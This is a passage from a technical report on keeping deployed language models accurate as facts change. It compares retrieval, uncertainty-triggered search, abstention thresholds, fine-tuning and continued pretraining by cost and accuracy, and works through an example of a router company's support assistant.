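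Even at 1.1 million queries, continued pretraining would answer far fewer questions correctly than retrieval. Retrieval gives 33.4 more correct answers per 100 queries and costs 90 cents for those queries. If a correct answer is worth more than about 2.7 cents to the company, retrieval is the better choice at any volume. A stronger update than Yang and colleagues' would narrow the gap, but only a much smaller gap would change this result.

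### Retrieving only when the model is unsure

If only one query in ten needs a new fact, searching for every query costs ten times as much per extra correct answer as searching only for the queries that need it. A system can instead answer from the model's weights first and search only when its uncertainty is high. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) measures uncertainty as the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 90% and 50% scores 0.40, so if the threshold is 0.3, the system searches and answers again. Raising the threshold reduces the number of searches but makes the answers given without one less accurate.

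Suppose an answer costs a without documents and b with them. Always searching costs b per query. Answering without documents first, then searching only for the share q of queries where the model is uncertain, costs a + qb per query on average. This saves money only if q is below 1 − a/b. If a is 0.1 cents and b is 1 cent, more than 10% of queries must skip the search. If measuring uncertainty takes ten sampled answers, a rises to 1 cent and this method cannot save money. A service without access to token probabilities may have to sample, and *AB-RAG* (2026) used three calls per answer for this reason.

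*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared 35 ways of deciding when to search. Eight were recent purpose-built systems, some of which search several times per question, and 27 were general uncertainty scores. All used Llama-3.1-8B and a keyword search of Wikipedia, and were tested on 500 questions from each of six datasets. For the uncertainty scores, a small classifier trained on labelled questions decided whether to search. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer.

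| Dataset | Never search | Always search | Best uncertainty score | Share of questions searched with that score | Best purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 81% | 49.6 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 96% | 29.8 |
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 28% | 66.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 98% | 45.6 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 99% | 43.8 |
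| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 99% | 14.0 |

The trigger was clearly useful on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer many questions without searching, and searching for every question lowered accuracy. It cut searches by almost three-quarters and scored 5 points higher than always searching. On four of the other datasets, it searched for at least 96% of questions, so it mostly just added a model call.

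Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores consistently beat constant retrieval in accuracy and efficiency. The table only partly supports this. Most accuracy gains are under 2 points, which is within the margin of error for 500 questions, and the uncertainty results use whichever score did best on each dataset. The reported number of model calls is one plus the share of questions searched, so it seems to leave out the extra samples that some scores require.

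The last three datasets contain questions that require combining facts from several documents. The purpose-built systems did best on these, with DRAGIN giving them a 7-point lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA. DRAGIN searches again whenever it becomes uncertain while writing, and it averaged 5.8 model calls and 2.9 searches per question. Rowen made between 29 and 80 model calls per question and did worse than DRAGIN on five of the six datasets.

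Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested the triggers under shift by training each classifier on one dataset and using it on another. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4% of its original value. The classifiers got noticeably worse at predicting whether the model could answer correctly without searching, but this tended to cause extra searches, which cost money and do little harm to the answers.

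However, the study tested domain shift and not facts that had changed after the cutoff, which a model can get wrong with high confidence. A service should therefore always search for facts that are known to change, such as prices, policies and office-holders, and use the uncertainty trigger only for the rest.

### Combining retrieval with abstention and updates

A system that uses retrieval still needs to withhold some answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that retrieved documents reduce uncertainty when they supply missing evidence but increase it when they are irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory. The system should therefore compute a new risk score after reading the documents and answer only if the score is below a threshold. Operators have to set that threshold using answers generated with retrieved documents.

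Deciding whether to trust an answer and deciding when to search may require different signals. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained one model to state its confidence after reasoning and another to write a marker whenever it became uncertain during reasoning. Each model answered, then searched once and answered again if its confidence was low or it had written the marker. Both did better than FLARE and DRAGIN, two systems that searched far more often. The paper recommends using the final confidence to decide whether to trust an answer and the marker to decide when to search.

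Even a good confidence score cannot catch every error caused by a bad document. A model that reads only the old returns policy will probably give the old return period with high confidence. The software can catch some of these cases with a simple rule, such as declining to answer when the index has no policy in force on the relevant date.

Retrieval can also supply the latest facts between periodic updates, but an update rarely pays for itself through fewer searches alone. At 10,000 queries a day, an update that lets 20% of queries skip a 0.9-cent search saves $18 a day and takes 64 days to recover its $1,152 cost. TiC-LM's monthly schedule would lose money if fewer searches were the only benefit, so frequent updates also need to improve the answers.

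Retraining can also make it less safe for a model to search only when its confidence is low. Suppose a model learns the current price of a subscription in training. It becomes confident about the price and stops searching for it, so it will give the wrong answer after the next price change. This is another reason to search for changeable facts regardless of confidence.

Companies that rent a model also depend on its provider's schedule. OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from existing ones after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, and it will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5, for example, on 11 December 2026. Labelled examples and a dated document index outlast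 any one model, so they are safer investments than a fine-tuned copy of a rented model.

### The case for systems that choose their own remedy

Wang and colleagues argue in their position paper that a system should diagnose each unfamiliar input and choose a response to it. Their main theoretical claim is that there is a "parameter coverage ceiling". They define the reachable set as all inputs that the model could handle with an acceptable expected loss after some practical adjustment of its weights, and inputs outside this set are beyond the ceiling.

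Wang and colleagues place two kinds of input there. The first needs information that is in neither the weights nor the data available for adjusting them, such as yesterday's news or a private document, and a search engine can supply it. The second needs more exact computation than a network can practically learn, such as multiplying two 20-digit numbers, which a calculator can do. They then prove that adding outside resources extends the set of inputs the system can handle, a result they call tautological.

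The argument about missing information is sound, but the limit comes from the data rather than the weights. If a developer trains a model on yesterday's news, the weights can store some of it, as the fact-editing experiments show. Retrieval has the same limit, since it cannot find a fact that is missing from its collection.

To count as agentic in the paper's sense, a system must do four things:

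- Diagnose whether an input is unfamiliar, and in what way.
- Choose between at least two responses, including one that changes the model's weights and one that does not.
- Use something outside the model, such as a search engine, a calculator or a person.
- Check the result, and return to an earlier step if the check fails.

A system can also break a question into parts or decline to answer. If a doctor asks about a new drug in an unfamiliar group of patients, the system could split the question, search for recent evidence on each part, and check the combined answer against its sources.

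They respond to seven objections and concede two, one only in part. They accept that searches and tools bring new kinds of failure, and that errors can build up over steps. If each of four steps works 95% of the time, all four succeed only 81% of the time. They reply that people can inspect a bad document or a failed calculation, but have nothing to inspect when a model invents an answer. They also withdraw an earlier claim that agentic methods include all the older ones, because choices made during training cannot be reproduced later.

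They argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because no amount of scale supplies a fact from after the training cutoff. They say their framework does more than rename retrieval and tool use, because neither involves choosing between remedies or checking the result. They defend applying it to text, images and graphs because the steps are the same even if the methods differ.

Another objection is that such systems are slow. Wang and colleagues propose running the full process only on inputs that the system flags as unfamiliar. However, a question about a chief executive who has since been replaced would not be flagged, and they offer no diagnostic method that solves this problem.

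Few existing systems meet the definition, so their success is only indirect evidence for it. Wang and colleagues accept this objection but see partial versions as a sign of where the field is heading. Their requirement that one response must change the weights is also hard to justify, because it excludes a service that rents its model, even if that service searches, checks its answers and passes difficult questions to a person.

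The evidence on costs favours using such systems selectively. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports 10 to 15 model calls per query for pipelines that refine and check their answers. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), an agent that explored files step by step scored 77.4 over 500 questions, compared with 74.7 for a single keyword search. The agent used 112.8 million tokens, while the keyword search used 2.9 million. At $2 per million tokens, each additional correct answer would cost about $16, though discounts for repeated text could lower this considerably. That price may be reasonable for a legal or medical question but not for most customer support.

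### Matching the remedy to the failure

An operator can do much of the diagnosis in advance by sorting a sample of errors by cause. The table gives a first remedy for each cause. Its costs use the illustrative prices above and leave out the time to build the software.

| Failure | First remedy | Speed | Fixed cost | Added cost per query | Labels needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is new or has changed | Search dated documents | Hours to days | Low | About 1 cent | A few hundred for testing | Old or off-target documents |
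| The model has the new fact but gives the old one | Add the date, then try a search | Minutes | Almost none | Negligible | A few hundred for testing | The date often does not help |
| Wrong format or unclear task rules | Instructions and examples | Hours | Low | About 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens | 5 to 50 examples and a test set | Examples that do not resemble new inputs |
| Unfamiliar but stable categories | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Days to weeks | Mostly labelling | Little or none | About 300 for training and 260 for testing | Forgetting |
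| No available answer fits | Pass the request to a person | Hours for a rule, days for a threshold | Labelling | The person's time | 100 or more | Confident errors get through |
| Some answers have become more common | Check accuracy for each class | Days | Labelling | None | A few dozen per class | Work on a harmless change |
| Exact calculation | A calculator or code | Days | Some programming | Up to about 3 cents | A test set | Wrong numbers entered into the tool |
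| Knowledge of a whole field is out of date | A newer model, or continued pretraining | Weeks | $1,000 or more for training | Little or none | A test set | Old prompts and thresholds stop working |

Suppose a company that makes home routers launches a new one. Its support assistant handles 5,000 questions a day, 1,000 of them now about the new router. When a detector raises an alarm, staff label 200 random answers and find errors in 44, or 22%, up from 10% before the launch. Sixteen of the errors are among the 160 answers about older products, where the error rate is still 10%. The other 28 are among the 40 answers about the new router. In 20 of these, the assistant gave wrong facts, and in eight it sent the customer to the wrong team because the router comes with a new kind of subscription.

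On the first day, the company adds a rule that sends staff every question that names the new router. The rule needs no further labels, but at $2 a question it costs about $2,000 a day. It also misses customers who write only "my router".

Over the next two days, engineers index the manual and the subscription terms, tagging each document with a product name and dates. The assistant then searches whenever a question names the new router or the customer's account lists one. For other questions, it searches only when its answer has low token probabilities. If those questions add 500 searches a day to the 1,000 for the new router, the total cost is $13.50 a day.

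Staff then label 150 of the assistant's new answers about the router. They use half to choose a threshold and the other 75 to test it. At that threshold, the assistant would answer 53 of the 75 test questions and get two wrong, which is just enough to show with 90% confidence that its error rate on the questions it answers is at most 10%. The assistant can now answer about 700 of the 1,000 daily questions. Staff handle the other 300 for $600, which saves $1,400 a day.

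Searching the manual does little to help the misdirected customers, because the manual does not cover how the company divides work between its teams. The company first adds a definition of the new subscription category and a few examples to the prompt. If errors remain after several weeks, it can fine-tune the model on requests that staff have sorted by hand, provided it uses a model whose weights it can train.

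Continued pretraining on the router's documents would be a poor use of $1,152. Even if it made every search unnecessary, the company would need 85 days to recover the cost, and a software update in that time could change how the router works. The company does better to keep the current weights until it moves to a newer model. Before customers use the new model, the company can rerun its labelled questions with it and set a new threshold.
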